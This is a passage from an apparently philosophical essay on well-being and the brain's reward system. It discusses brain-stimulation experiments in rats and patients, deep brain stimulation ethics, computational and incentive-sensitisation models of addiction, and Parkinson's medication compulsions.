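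Rats also endured painful shocks to get the current. In one test, a rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, then had to cross an electrified grid to reach another. Well-fed rats tolerated more painful shocks for stimulation than rats that had gone a day without food tolerated for a meal. Whether rats became sated depended on where the electrode was. A rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. Another, with an electrode in the septal area, pressed 1,000 times when it had the pedal for one hour a day, and the same number when it had the pedal for 24 hours.

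Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, tested hungry rats that could press for food or for brain stimulation, and some chose the stimulation. In experiments of this kind, rats have gone without food to the point of starvation. Food and stimulation are usually both available for only a limited time each day, so a rat that spends that time on stimulation cannot make up for it by eating later.

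### What the pressing shows

Olds first wondered whether rats wanted the current or pressed compulsively just because they were in a small box with a pedal, so he put the pedal at the end of a maze. Hungry rats took over 100 seconds to reach it on their first run of the first day, and about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the first runs of the next three days. They had not yet received any current on those days, so they must have remembered where to get it and hurried there.

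Another observation suggests something closer to a compulsion than to pleasure. When the experimenters turned off the current, the first rat in the lever box pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. A single shock from the experimenters started it pressing again. A rat that had lost a great pleasure might have kept trying for longer. An urge renewed by each burst of current would explain both why the rat gave up and why it started again.

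Neither result shows that the rats enjoyed the current. A rat can remember a place and run to it because it wants what is there, even if it doesn't enjoy it. Rats that eat greedily under stimulation don't seem to like the food any more than before, and they may not like the current either.

An electrode also excites many kinds of cell near its tip, so these experiments could not show which ones mattered. In 2015 Vincent Pascoli and colleagues let mice use light to stimulate their own dopamine cells. When doing so also brought an electric shock, only some of the mice persisted. Stimulating dopamine cells can therefore be enough to make some animals work and endure pain for more.

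### B-19 and Heath's programme

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist in New Orleans, began putting electrodes into patients' brains in the 1950s. His best-known patient was a young man whom he called B-19, who had electrodes around the septal area and the accumbens. B-19 eagerly pressed the button that stimulated his brain and protested whenever Heath's team took it away. Heath wrote in 1972 that stimulation gave B-19 "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth", along with sexual arousal and a compulsion to masturbate.

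Heath and his colleague Charles Moan used the stimulation to try to make B-19, who was gay, heterosexual. As part of this attempt, they arranged for him to have sex with a female prostitute in the laboratory. Many of Heath's earlier patients had schizophrenia, and it is doubtful how freely they could consent to having electrodes in their brains. Ethicists have since called such experiments dubious even by the standards of their day.

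The abuse also makes the evidence less reliable. B-19's doctors hoped for a particular sexual response and controlled his access to the button, so he had reason to tell them what they wanted to hear.

### A woman who stimulated herself all day

In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a middle-aged American woman with severe chronic pain. Surgeons had placed an electrode in her right thalamus and given her a stimulator she could adjust at home. According to Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, she found the current had an erotic effect, turned it up almost to full power and pressed the button repeatedly.

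Over the next two years she lost interest in her husband and children, neglected her hygiene and spent whole days stimulating herself. The current repeatedly disturbed her heart rhythm, and she developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust it. Eventually her family pressed her to get help.

Nautilus writes that the stimulation felt so good that the patient ignored every other discomfort. *Affective Neuroscience of Pleasure* (2008) quotes passages from Portenoy's report that describe a much less pleasant experience. When doctors stimulated her in the clinic, she described erotic sensations "often intermixed with an undercurrent of anxiety". She also alternated between feeling hot and cold, and was so thirsty that she drank throughout the session.

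### Wanting without pleasure

*Affective Neuroscience of Pleasure*, by Berridge and Morten Kringelbach, uses both patients to argue that the "pleasure electrodes" may have produced wanting with little or no liking. If the current made the button and everything around it more attractive, a person might press it thousands of times without enjoying it or expecting to. That person might also say that life seemed more desirable and worth pursuing, which is easy to mistake for a report of pleasure.

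They point out that nobody quoted B-19 as saying that the current felt nice. It aroused him and made him want more sex, just as it made him want to press the button, but it never brought him to orgasm or replaced sex. Portenoy's patient also had no orgasm, and her account is mostly about thirst and anxiety.

This reading is correct that pressing, pleading and protesting are evidence only of wanting. But it doesn't easily explain Heath's own phrase, which begins with the word "pleasure". Heath was studying pleasure, so he may have supplied the word himself. But if the phrase was only his summary, the lack of a recorded exclamation is weak evidence against pleasure, because a doctor summarising what a patient felt doesn't need to copy down every "oh, that's nice". The lack of an orgasm is even weaker evidence, since people enjoy plenty of sexual arousal that doesn't end in one. Warmth and goodwill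 would also be strange things to feel if the patient had only an urge.

B-19 probably got some pleasure from the current and wanted it far more than the pleasure would explain. Heath's evidence is too poor to support a stronger conclusion.

The case for wanting without pleasure is stronger for Portenoy's patient, who described a mostly unpleasant experience. But she had the electrode because she was in constant pain, and if the current also relieved that pain, the relief would explain some of her pressing. To find out, her doctors would have had to compare her pain with the current on and off and check whether she pressed less on days when she was in less pain.

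Anatomy is another reason to expect more wanting than liking from an electrode. The hotspots for liking are smaller than the system for wanting, as Berridge and Kringelbach note in *Pleasure systems in the brain* (2015), so the current is likely to miss them unless a surgeon aims at one. *Affective Neuroscience of Pleasure* therefore allows that some electrodes, past or future, may cause real pleasure.

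Electrodes can at least change how someone feels immediately, as a patient of the neurologist Helen Mayberg showed. In 2003 Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano operated on a former nurse with depression that no other treatment had relieved. They used deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes pass current to a chosen part of the brain. The target was area 25, a small patch of cortex that becomes active when people think of something sad. Mayberg had told the woman to report anything she noticed, however irrelevant it seemed.

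Nautilus recounts that the lowest contact on the electrode had no effect even at 9 volts. When the team switched to a contact half a millimetre higher, at 6 volts, the woman asked whether they were doing something to her. She felt a sudden great calm that lasted until the current stopped, and compared it to finding the first shoots of spring after a long winter.

This is better evidence than anything Heath published about B-19's pleasure, because the nurse spoke up without a prompt and the effect came and went with the current. But it concerns a different target, Area 25, which has connections to the reward system. Mayberg thinks that stimulating it removes something painful without adding anything positive. The nurse also had no button, so nobody learned whether she would have pressed it all day.

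### The Tübingen patient, volt by volt

Doctors have since put electrodes directly into the reward system to treat psychiatric illness. One patient was a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder, a condition of unwanted thoughts and rituals that a person feels driven to repeat. He also had an anxiety disorder. His electrodes were in the nucleus accumbens, and they had helped. When his battery needed replacing he went to a hospital in Tübingen, where the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts. At each one the man rated his happiness and his anxiety on a scale from 1 to 10. Nautilus gives these results:

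| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | About normal | About normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts the patient broke into a huge smile and said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts he felt an almost uncontrollable ecstasy, and his anxiety came back nearly as strongly as at 1 volt.

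The anxiety may have been a natural response to losing control, but the spread of the current may also have caused it. Olds found that a stronger current reaches cells further from the tip of the electrode. When the electrode was in the middle of a rat's hypothalamus, pressing rose with the current, then dropped for a while as the current spread to neighbouring cells that rats avoid stimulating. Something similar could have happened in Tübingen between 4 and 5 volts. If so, more current doesn't always mean more reward, and nobody can find the happiest setting just by raising the current.

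Berridge's doubts about B-19 apply much less to this man. He wasn't pressing anything, he rated how happy he felt, and his expression matched his rating. If he knew that the voltage was rising, though, he may have expected to feel better, and a rating made within minutes of a change can't show how he would feel over a month at 4 volts.

The patient and Synofzik settled on 3 volts, which brought the patient close to normal on both scales without draining the battery too fast. The next day, before going home, the patient said that he felt fine but would like to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks, and asked for a higher voltage. Synofzik refused. The patient eventually stopped coming to his check-ups, and the hospital lost track of him.

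### The case for refusing

Synofzik and two colleagues discussed the request in a 2012 article, "How Happy Is Too Happy?". They found nothing wrong in principle with using electrodes to make people happier, including healthy people. Their objections were practical ones: nobody had shown that it would benefit anyone, it could do serious harm, and it was expensive.

Nautilus reports that the system costs $20,000, and the operation and hospital care another $50,000 to $100,000. A healthy person would pay $70,000 to $120,000 to become happier and would need a new battery every three to five years. The surgeon would also have less time for patients who cannot walk or eat without trembling. These are strong reasons not to operate on healthy people, but the man in Tübingen already had electrodes, and the only downside of another volt would have been shorter battery life.

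The risk of harm is more relevant to him. A small change in the settings can turn a healthy good mood into hypomania, a milder form of mania in which people may sleep little, overspend and take risks while feeling marvellous. Someone in this state has trouble recognising it. Other known side effects of deep brain stimulation include aggression, poor memory and a higher risk of suicide, and they vary with the part of the brain being stimulated.

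Synofzik also told his patient that people should leave room for their moods to move in both directions, so that good events can feel good. A man who is at 10 on the scale before breakfast cannot go higher when his sister visits. A hedonist may reply that he loses nothing, because he was already at 10. But if mood helps people learn whether things are getting better or worse, as Eldar and colleagues propose, he could learn nothing from a mood stuck at the top, and he might stay in a bad job or marriage because it felt fine.

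The article compares the stimulator to a heart pacemaker, which patients do not set for themselves. Nautilus objects that most people know little about regulating a heartbeat but are experts on their own moods. The comparison fits the consequences of a mood better than the mood itself. The man knew better than any doctor whether he felt happy at 4 volts, but not whether he would still be sleeping, working and on good terms with his family after six weeks of it.

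Doctors disagree about how likely patients are to keep asking for more stimulation. Mayberg considers it naive to stimulate the reward system, and expects patients to demand more and more current. Thomas Schläpfer, a psychiatrist in Bonn who treats depression by stimulating a bundle of fibres in the reward system, says he has never seen hypomania in these patients. The worst effect he has seen from too much current is a tingling like that from too much coffee. Bewernick and colleagues reported in 2010 that five of ten people whose major depression was treated by stimulating the accumbens had responded after a year. Schläpfer's experience counts against the idea that every electrode in the reward system creates another B-19. But doctors chose his patients' doses, whereas Portenoy's patient controlled both the button and the strength of the current.

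Lack of evidence is the weakest of the three objections, because evidence could be collected. Synofzik could have tried 3.5 volts for two weeks, with regular check-ups and a relative watching for signs of hypomania, and turned the voltage down if it went badly.

### Happy with her symptoms

Like the man in Tübingen, a young Dutch woman wanted happiness from brain stimulation, but her treatment, unlike his, was not working. The psychiatrist Damiaan Denys, who told a newspaper about her in 2007, had implanted electrodes to treat her obsessive-compulsive disorder. Her compulsions did not diminish, but at certain settings she suddenly felt very happy. She asked him to leave the settings alone because she finally felt well. Denys told her his job was to free her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and switched the device off.

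Denys's reason concerns the limits of medicine and doesn't settle whether his patient was better off. A competent patient may refuse treatment, but a doctor doesn't have to provide whatever she asks for. A surgeon may decline to straighten a healthy nose without claiming that the operation would leave the patient no happier. Denys could likewise have been entitled to switch the device off even if doing so made his patient's life worse.

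The limits of Denys's job are also blurry in her case because they depend on the diagnosis. If the woman had been depressed as well as compulsive, her new mood might count as a successful treatment for the depression, but if it was the start of hypomania, it was a side effect.

Her happiness arguably did her little good, because it came from the current and nothing in her life had improved to give her a reason for it. Her compulsions may have kept her from working or seeing friends as much as before. The philosopher L. W. Sumner holds that well-being consists in authentic happiness, which requires a person to find her life satisfying, know the facts about it and judge it by values that are really hers. Someone who knows that her mood comes from a battery, and that she still spends hours on her rituals, may well decide that her life isn't going well.

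But she may understand all this and still judge that being happy and compulsive is better than being miserable and compulsive. It would be high-handed to tell her she is wrong, particularly if no other treatment is left. Under Sumner's theory, the current would then benefit her, unless it had also changed the values she used to make that judgment.

It is hard to say whether it had. David DeGrazia holds that a new outlook is a person's own if she knows how it came about and approves of it afterwards. Others require her to approve before the change. The Dutch woman meets DeGrazia's standard if she understood what the current was doing, but nobody can say whether she would have approved beforehand, since the happiness took everyone by surprise. Denys could have asked her again with the device off. If she still wanted it back, there would be much less reason to suspect that the wish came from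 the current rather than from her.

### How the four views judge these patients

Hedonists need to know how much pleasure each patient felt. If Berridge and Kringelbach are right about Portenoy's patient, the current gave her little pleasure and years of anxiety and thirst, and hedonism implies that it harmed her. Her case is less embarrassing for hedonists than Smart's electrode operator, whom Smart stipulates to be enjoying himself. The Dutch woman is a harder case for them, because if her happiness was real and wouldn't have led to greater misery later, most hedonists must say that Denys harmed her by ending it. Bramble could reply that the same pleasure repeated every day would soon have stopped adding anything to her well-being.

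How well these patients did, judged by the innate reward function, depends on whether the function scores events or signals. Portenoy's patient may have had a wonderful two years if it scores signals, but she did badly if it scores events, because she gave up her family's company and damaged her heart and her finger. The Dutch woman's life contained no more rewarding events than before, so if the function scores events, her feeling happy doesn't raise her score unless pleasure is itself one of the things it scores.

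For desire theorists, the man in Tübingen has the strongest claim. He had tried 4 volts, so he was better informed than someone who has only imagined being happier, and he asked for more the next day, when the high had passed and his mood was close to normal. B-19's pleading suggests that the current appealed to him, which is what Heathwood requires of a desire that matters. Portenoy's patient may have been more like Quinn's man with the radios, who has an urge to turn them on but sees nothing appealing in doing so.

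Desire theorists have a harder time explaining why neglecting her family was bad for her. She no longer cared about her husband and children, so neglecting them frustrated none of the desires she had at the time. To count the neglect as a loss to her, a desire theorist has to appeal to what she wanted before the operation or to what she would have wanted without the current. Both appeals raised problems in the case of the teacher who learns to love her implant.

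An objective list theorist can say that the woman who kept pressing for stimulation lost her family life and her health, and that no amount of pressing made up for them. The theorist may judge the Dutch woman's case more favorably. She lost nothing further because of the stimulation, and if pleasure is on the list, she gained something. The theorist would change this verdict if contentment made her stop looking for a treatment that worked, because she might then never get back the friends or the job she had lost to her compulsions.

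### What better reports would settle

Much of the uncertainty comes from how doctors described these patients. The account of B-19 is based on a few phrases from a psychiatrist who had his own aims, and the man in Tübingen rated each setting only once.

A better study would switch the current on and off in random order, without telling the patient or the interviewer when it was on. The patient would rate pleasure, the urge to continue, pain and anxiety separately, and the researchers would publish the patient's own words. If the urge rose and pleasure did not, Berridge's reading would be right for that electrode. If both rose together, and the patient pressed less when the pleasure faded, Heath would have been closer to the truth.

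The study would also need to last for months. Researchers would ask patients what they wanted with the current on and again with it off, and ask relatives how the patients were sleeping, working and behaving at home. The follow-up would show whether a setting that scores 10 on the first afternoon still gets that score months later, and whether patients who can adjust their own current turn it up, as Mayberg predicts.

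More careful reports would do less to settle the argument about the Dutch woman, because nobody disputes that she felt happy and still had her compulsions. The four views differ on how much her happiness was worth.

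## How addictive drugs distort reward learning

Addictive drugs act on much of the same circuitry as the electrodes did, and far more people take them. A smoker who has bought cigarettes every day for twenty years seems to prefer smoking to anything else the money could buy. Desire theorists would normally treat such consistent choices as good evidence of what benefits her. But the nicotine in the early packets may have changed the system behind her later choices.

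### How drugs raise dopamine

Every drug that people or animals reliably take by choice resembles some chemical the brain already uses, according to *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021). Cocaine stops dopamine cells from taking back the dopamine they release, so dopamine builds up in the gaps between cells. Amphetamine makes the cells release more of their stored dopamine. Nicotine excites dopamine cells by activating receptors for another messenger, acetylcholine.

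Opioids such as heroin and morphine work less directly. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, explain that opioids quieten inhibitory cells that normally hold the dopamine cells back. Opioids also act on the receptors that produce liking in the hedonic hotspots, so they can increase pleasure independently of dopamine.

These routes leave some results unexplained. *Cocaine reward and locomotion stimulation in mice with reduced dopamine transporter expression* reports that mice with very little of the protein that cocaine blocks still came to prefer a chamber where they had received cocaine, as much as normal mice did. Either the little protein they had left was enough, or cocaine is also rewarding for some other reason. Some researchers doubt that opioid addiction needs dopamine. Robinson and Berridge (2026) acknowledge this controversy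 in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, but argue that dopamine does matter in opioid addiction.

The rises in dopamine can be large. In 1988 Gaetano Di Chiara and Assunta Imperato compared several drugs in rats by microdialysis, in which a thin probe in the brain collects fluid for chemical analysis. Other researchers have used the same method for food and sex. These are approximate peaks in the nucleus accumbens:

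| Event or drug | Dopamine, as a share of the resting level |
|---|---|
| Food | 150% |
| Sex | 200% |
| Morphine | 200% |
| Nicotine | 200% |
| Cocaine | 350% |
| Amphetamine | 1,000% |

The figures depend on the dose, how hungry the rat is, and what it is fed. The experimenters injected the drugs, and a rat that chooses its own dose may respond differently.

A more serious limit is that each sample takes several minutes to collect, so microdialysis misses brief bursts. If an unexpected bite of food raised dopamine to ten times its resting level for one second in every minute, the average would be (10 + 59) ÷ 60 = 1.15 times the resting level, and the probe would record 115%. The table therefore shows that cocaine and amphetamine keep dopamine high for longer than a meal does, but not how their peaks compare with a brief burst from food. It also doesn't separate all drugs from natural rewards,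 since morphine and nicotine raise dopamine about as much as sex does.

### Redish's model of a surge that learning cannot cancel

When a natural reward becomes predictable, the prediction error falls to zero and learning stops. Redish proposed in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004) that this never happens with cocaine, because the drug raises dopamine chemically no matter how well the user predicts the dose. If dopamine carries the prediction error, the brain would treat every dose as better than expected.

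Redish added a surge, D, to the usual error and made D the smallest value the error can take. Leaving out the discount for delay, and supposing that nothing else of value follows the dose, his rule is:

prediction error = the larger of (reward − learned value + D) and D

Suppose that a dose and a meal are both worth 10, that the learning rate is 0.5 and that D is 2:

| Dose or meal | Error for the drug | Learned value of the drug | Learned value of the meal |
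|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 10.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 11.5 | 9.375 |
| 5 | 2 | 12.5 | 9.69 |
| 6 | 2 | 13.5 | 9.84 |

The meal's learned value approaches 10 and stays there. The drug's learned value rises by at least 1 with every dose, because the error is never below 2 and the learning rate halves it. By the 43rd dose, the user would value the drug more than something actually worth 50. After 100 doses, the drug's learned value has reached 107.5, although each dose is still worth only 10.

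This runaway growth depends on the error having a minimum. If the drug only added 2 to each error, the learned value would settle at 12, where the error is zero, and the user would permanently overrate the drug by a small amount. Redish's model relies on the stronger assumption that no amount of expectation can cancel the surge.

In Redish's model, an addict doesn't always choose the drug. The surge in the simulations was only a fortieth of the size of the reward, and simulated users often took the alternative if it was large enough, though less often after many doses than after few. This fits evidence that cocaine users offered a choice between cocaine and money take less cocaine as the sum rises. Raising the price also reduced simulated drug use, but only about half as steeply as it reduced the pursuit of natural rewards. The model may also explain why giving patients vouchers for staying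 off drugs helps, though not always. Redish predicts that vouchers will work best early on, before the drug's learned value has grown too much.

Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that the value really grows without limit, since the brain compensates for repeated drug use. In one variant, he multiplied the effect of dopamine by 0.99 after every dose, which leaves about 37% of it after 100 doses. The values then stayed finite, and the simulated users behaved much as before. Dezfouli and colleagues (2009) revised the model so that long exposure raises the level of reward that counts as ordinary, which would make the rest of life less rewarding by comparison.

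### Tests of the model

Kamin found that once one signal predicts an outcome, rats learn almost nothing about a second signal added to it, an effect called blocking. Redish's most distinctive prediction is that if cocaine is always a surprise, rats should learn about the second signal too.

Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested this in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus* and found that the first signal blocked learning about the second, just as it does with food.

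A second experiment tested whether rats can learn that cocaine is worse than they expected. Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010), in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, trained rats on two levers that both delivered a large dose, then cut the dose on one. In Redish's model, the value of the lever with the smaller dose should keep rising. If the rats had come to value it at 50, and it now delivered a reward of 3 with a surge of 1, the ordinary error would be 3 − 50 + 1 = −46, but the model's rule would replace it with +1. Instead, the rats' preference for that lever fell. Marks and colleagues concluded that rats correct their expectations of cocaine in the ordinary way.

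Dopamine can still prevent blocking. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues used light to activate rats' dopamine cells just as an expected reward arrived, and the rats learned about the redundant cue. Redish was therefore right about the effect of an extra burst of dopamine, but cocaine may not supply one at the right moment. Even injected cocaine takes seconds to reach the brain and minutes to wear off, so its effect is timed much less precisely than that of a flash of light. Expecting cocaine may also weaken the dopamine surge, since rats whose cues reliably predicted the drug released less dopamine in response to it than rats whose cues were unreliable.

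Other evidence fits the model better. The model predicts that experienced users will have two bursts of dopamine, one at the cue and one at the drug, whereas a predictable natural reward produces only the first. *Disordered gambling* reports that rats taking cocaine show both bursts, but that tests in people have been less clear. In 2014 Adi Jaffe and colleagues reported that blocking failed in rats that worked unusually hard for nicotine. The model might therefore describe a vulnerable minority better than the average rat, though this subgroup result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

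The 2004 model has failed its clearest tests as a general account of cocaine. Gambling is also a problem for it, because people become addicted to slot machines without taking any drug that could add D. Redish's later work treats addiction as a collection of faults in several decision-making systems, and a distorted prediction error is only one of these faults.

### Wanting that grows while liking does not

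Robinson and Berridge's incentive sensitisation theory is based on sensitisation, where a drug's effect grows with repeated use instead of shrinking as it does in tolerance. In vulnerable people and animals, intermittent doses make the dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and its cues, and this can last for years after the last dose. Because dopamine drives wanting rather than liking, the desire for the drug grows without a matching increase in pleasure. The theory does not need a prediction error that never falls to zero.

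A sensitised system is overactive only in bursts, when a person sees a lighter or vividly imagines a dose, and its response depends on the setting. Flight attendants who smoke typically start to crave a cigarette only towards the end of a long flight, when they will soon be able to smoke. Stress and excitement can strengthen cravings, which helps to explain why people relapse months after withdrawal has passed.

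Robinson and Berridge do not claim that liking has to fall, although they admit that a figure in their 1993 article gave that impression. Researchers who followed drinkers for ten years found that those who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it "remained high and stable". The pleasure these drinkers got from alcohol no longer explained how much they drank.

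In another experiment, cocaine users chose between two buttons. On one day, one button delivered saline and the other a dose of cocaine too small to have a detectable effect on the heart. The users said that both buttons were worthless and that they were pressing them equally often, but they pressed the cocaine button more. People given very low doses of morphine behaved similarly. A hedonist could suggest that the users felt a faint pleasure without noticing it, as Bramble allows. Even so, anyone who measured their well-being by counting presses would have recorded a preference that the users sincerely denied.

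Rats can be made to pursue something unpleasant. A normal rat touches an electrified rod once or twice and then keeps away. Researchers stimulated part of the amygdala, which is connected to the dopamine system, each time a rat came near the rod. These rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. The experiment shows that wanting can separate completely from liking, but not how often this happens in human addiction. Robinson and Berridge suggest it only for a few extreme cases.

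A rival explanation, associated with the neuroscientist George Koob, is that addicts take drugs mainly to escape distress. On this view, the brain counteracts each high with an opposing low, which grows with repeated use. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs for relief, but argue that this can't be the whole explanation, since cocaine withdrawal is often fairly mild and people relapse after completing detoxification. Supporters of Koob's view cite a loss of dopamine receptors in addicts as evidence that their reward system has become less responsive. Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy drug use may cause this loss, and that the same people often respond strongly to drug cues.

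Incentive sensitisation also does not account for what normally restrains wanting. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* calls the theory useful but incomplete, because it leaves out how people respond to frustration while seeking a drug. Robinson and Berridge themselves accept that damage to self-control can make addiction worse.

### Gambling on a prescription

Some of the best human evidence comes from Parkinson's patients, who don't take their medication to get high. The disease destroys dopamine cells, and doctors treat it with L-DOPA or with dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Unmedicated patients are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or develop behavioural addictions. But Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45% of patients on modern agonists may experience strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling,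 shopping, sex or eating.

Other estimates are much lower. In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published a survey of 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada, of whom 13.6% had at least one such compulsion:

| Compulsion | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Buying | 5.7% |
| Gambling | 5.0% |
| Binge eating | 4.3% |
| Sexual behaviour | 3.5% |

The figures add up to more than 13.6% because some patients had more than one compulsion. A survey taken at one time misses people whose compulsions have ended or not yet begun, so it will find fewer cases than a study that follows patients for years.

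Compulsions affected 17.1% of the patients taking an agonist and 6.9% of the others. Doctors had not assigned the drugs at random, and they tend to give agonists to younger patients, who may be more prone to compulsions anyway. But the urges usually fade after doctors reduce or stop the agonist, which is hard to explain by age.

A smaller group of patients crave L-DOPA itself and take far more than prescribed, sometimes visiting several neurologists to get it. Robinson and Berridge report that these patients do not like the medicine more than others do. Brain imaging found that the more dopamine L-DOPA released in them, the more they said they wanted it, but they did not say they liked it more. *Parkinson's disease under dopamine replacement therapy as a human framework* considers this the closest of these conditions to drug addiction, and says that the gambling and shopping share only some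 features with addictions in other people.

A retired accountant who has never gambled might start a dopamine agonist at 65 and lose his savings on slot machines within a year. He chose each bet, perhaps eagerly. But if he loses interest when his dose falls and is horrified by what he did, it would be perverse to treat those bets as evidence of what was good for him. However, we can't dismiss every desire that a medicine produces. L-DOPA may restore a patient's wish to see her friends, and she may be grateful for that wish whatever her dose.

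### Whether drugs hijack the brain

All these drugs hijack the reward system in the sense that they bypass the events it evolved to register. But people often use "hijack" to mean something stronger, that the drug takes control and leaves the user unable to choose anything else.

The best recent support for the stronger claim comes from a 2024 study in mice. Bowen Tan and colleagues recorded from individual cells in the nucleus accumbens while mice received cocaine or morphine, ate when hungry and drank when thirsty. The drugs activated many of the same cells as food and water did, but more strongly. Repeated doses disorganised the cells' responses to food and water, and the mice ate and drank less. The cells' activity had reflected the animals' needs fairly well, but it now did so less accurately, even when the mice were responding to food rather than the drug.

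Repeated drug use can crowd out natural rewards, but it can also strengthen responses to cues for rewards other than the drug. *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation* reports that rats with a history of cocaine pressed a lever more when they saw a cue for a reward other than cocaine, while the same cue hardly affected rats without that history. Cocaine seems to have made them more responsive to cues in general. How strongly an animal responds to a food cue is separate from how much it eats, so a mouse might eat less and still find signs of food more compelling.

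Experiments that offer animals another reward besides the drug count against the stronger claim. In 2007 Magalie Lenoir and colleagues let rats choose between an injection of cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, and 94% preferred the sweet water. Larger doses of cocaine didn't change this, and even rats that had been taking more and more cocaine switched to the sweet water. In 2018 Marco Venniro and colleagues found that rats used to taking methamphetamine nearly always chose to open a door to another rat instead of taking the drug. They chose the drug more often when the researchers delayed the meeting or shocked them for choosing company.

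How hard an animal works for a drug can overstate how much the animal values it. In one common test, each reward requires more lever presses than the last, and researchers record the point at which the rat gives up. By this measure, rats seemed to value cocaine highly, yet they preferred sweet water when they could choose. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* attributes part of the difference to cocaine being a stimulant, which makes rats press more for any reward. When the experimenters imposed a ten-minute wait after each reward to let the stimulant effect wear off, rats gave up on cocaine at about the same point as on sweet water. The wait did not change how hard they worked for the water.

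Saccharin contains no calories, so the choice of sweet water doesn't quite show that real needs outweigh false signals. Company is a better example of a natural good, but it doesn't always outweigh the drug. *Preventive Strength of Dyadic Social Interaction* reports that four 15-minute sessions with another mouse removed mice's preference for a place where they had received cocaine, but that four more sessions with cocaine restored it.

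Most people who try an addictive drug do not become addicted. In an American survey that James Anthony and colleagues published in 1994, about 32% of people who had ever used tobacco had become dependent on it, compared with 23% for heroin, 17% for cocaine and 15% for alcohol. Robinson and Berridge put the share for heroin higher, at 25–40%, but say that fewer than 4% of people prescribed opioids for pain develop a problem. The size of the dopamine rise is evidently a poor guide to the risk, since nicotine raises dopamine less than cocaine does. It probably matters a great deal that tobacco is cheap, legal and easy to take twenty times a day.

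Robinson and Berridge propose a middle position for people who do become addicted. An addict may resist her urge many times, but it resembles the hunger of someone who is starving, and one lapse among hundreds of temptations may be enough for a relapse. This seems a fairer description than either "hijacked" or "freely chosen". It also means that an addict's choices still contain some information, because they respond to price, company and the available alternatives.

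### Whether addicts do well by pleasure or by desire

Persisting with something despite suffering for it does not show that it is bad for a person. Redish points out that the gymnast Kerri Strug vaulted on a sprained ankle at the 1996 Olympics and that Osip Mandelstam kept writing poetry after Stalin imprisoned him for it. He also uses the philosopher Jerome Wakefield's distinction between a system that isn't working as it should and a condition that does harm. Under this distinction, a drug could distort reward learning without making the user's life worse.

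By a hedonist's standard, whether a drug makes an addict's life better or worse depends partly on which days are compared. Suppose a woman's days averaged 5 units of pleasure before she used heroin. After a year of use, they average 1 if she goes without it and 4 if she takes it. Each morning the dose makes her day better by 3, so choosing it makes sense, but her days on heroin are still worse than her days before she started. If Koob is right about distress, many addicts are in this position. If Robinson and Berridge are right, some of them may keep choosing the drug even after it has stopped improving their days at all. But hedonists can't say that every addict does badly, because a smoker who enjoys each cigarette and dies at ninety in a road accident may have gained from the habit.

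The desire theory gives a less definite answer because addicts' desires conflict. *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2012) suggests that the drug raises its own value at the level of habit while the person's considered judgement of it stays low. Parfit's addict had a free and harmless supply, but a real addict may also want to keep her job and her marriage. If those desires are strong enough, she does badly even when every craving counts in full. Under Heathwood's version, a craving counts only if the drug genuinely appeals to her, and the cocaine on the second button apparently did not have that appeal.

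Timing produces another conflict. People and animals tend to value a reward at its size divided by (1 + *k* × delay), where *k* measures impatience, and addicts have particularly high values of *k*. Suppose a cigarette is worth 6 and the benefit of refusing it, which comes two days later, is worth 10. If *k* is 1 per day, the values change as the cigarette gets nearer:

| When the smoker decides | Cigarette | Refusing it |
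|---|---|---|
| Ten days before | 6 ÷ 11 = 0.55 | 10 ÷ 13 = 0.77 |
| With the cigarette in her hand | 6 | 10 ÷ 3 = 3.33 |

A smoker may sincerely prefer not to smoke next week, then smoke when next week comes. Both are her choices, so choice alone can't show which is better for her. In 2004 Bernheim and Rangel treated some choices that drug cues trigger as mistakes, and relied instead on the choices people make in a cooler state. This is reasonable if the cue increases wanting without adding pleasure or information. But people in a cooler state can also misjudge what they will feel later. A smoker who has no craving halfway through a long flight may be in a good position to decide that she wants to quit, but not to predict how she will feel when the plane lands.

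## What happens when a reward measure is maximised

A dopamine reading is a poor guide to how a heavy cocaine user's life is going, but drug users distort the signal only as a side effect of taking the drug. A person, company or machine trying to raise the signal would have a reason to look for whatever distortion raised it most.

### A brain measure that worked

Brain measurements can be useful when nobody gains much by distorting them. *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem* (Krajbich et al., 2009) applied brain scans to an old problem in economics. A public good, such as a street light, benefits everyone nearby whether or not they paid for it. If a town charges households according to how much they say they value the light, each has a reason to understate that value and let the neighbours pay.

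The experimenters told each participant privately whether a shared good would be worth a high or a low sum of money to them. A computer program then predicted from the participant's brain scan whether the value was high or low. It was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Participants also reported their value, and what they paid depended on both the report and the prediction.

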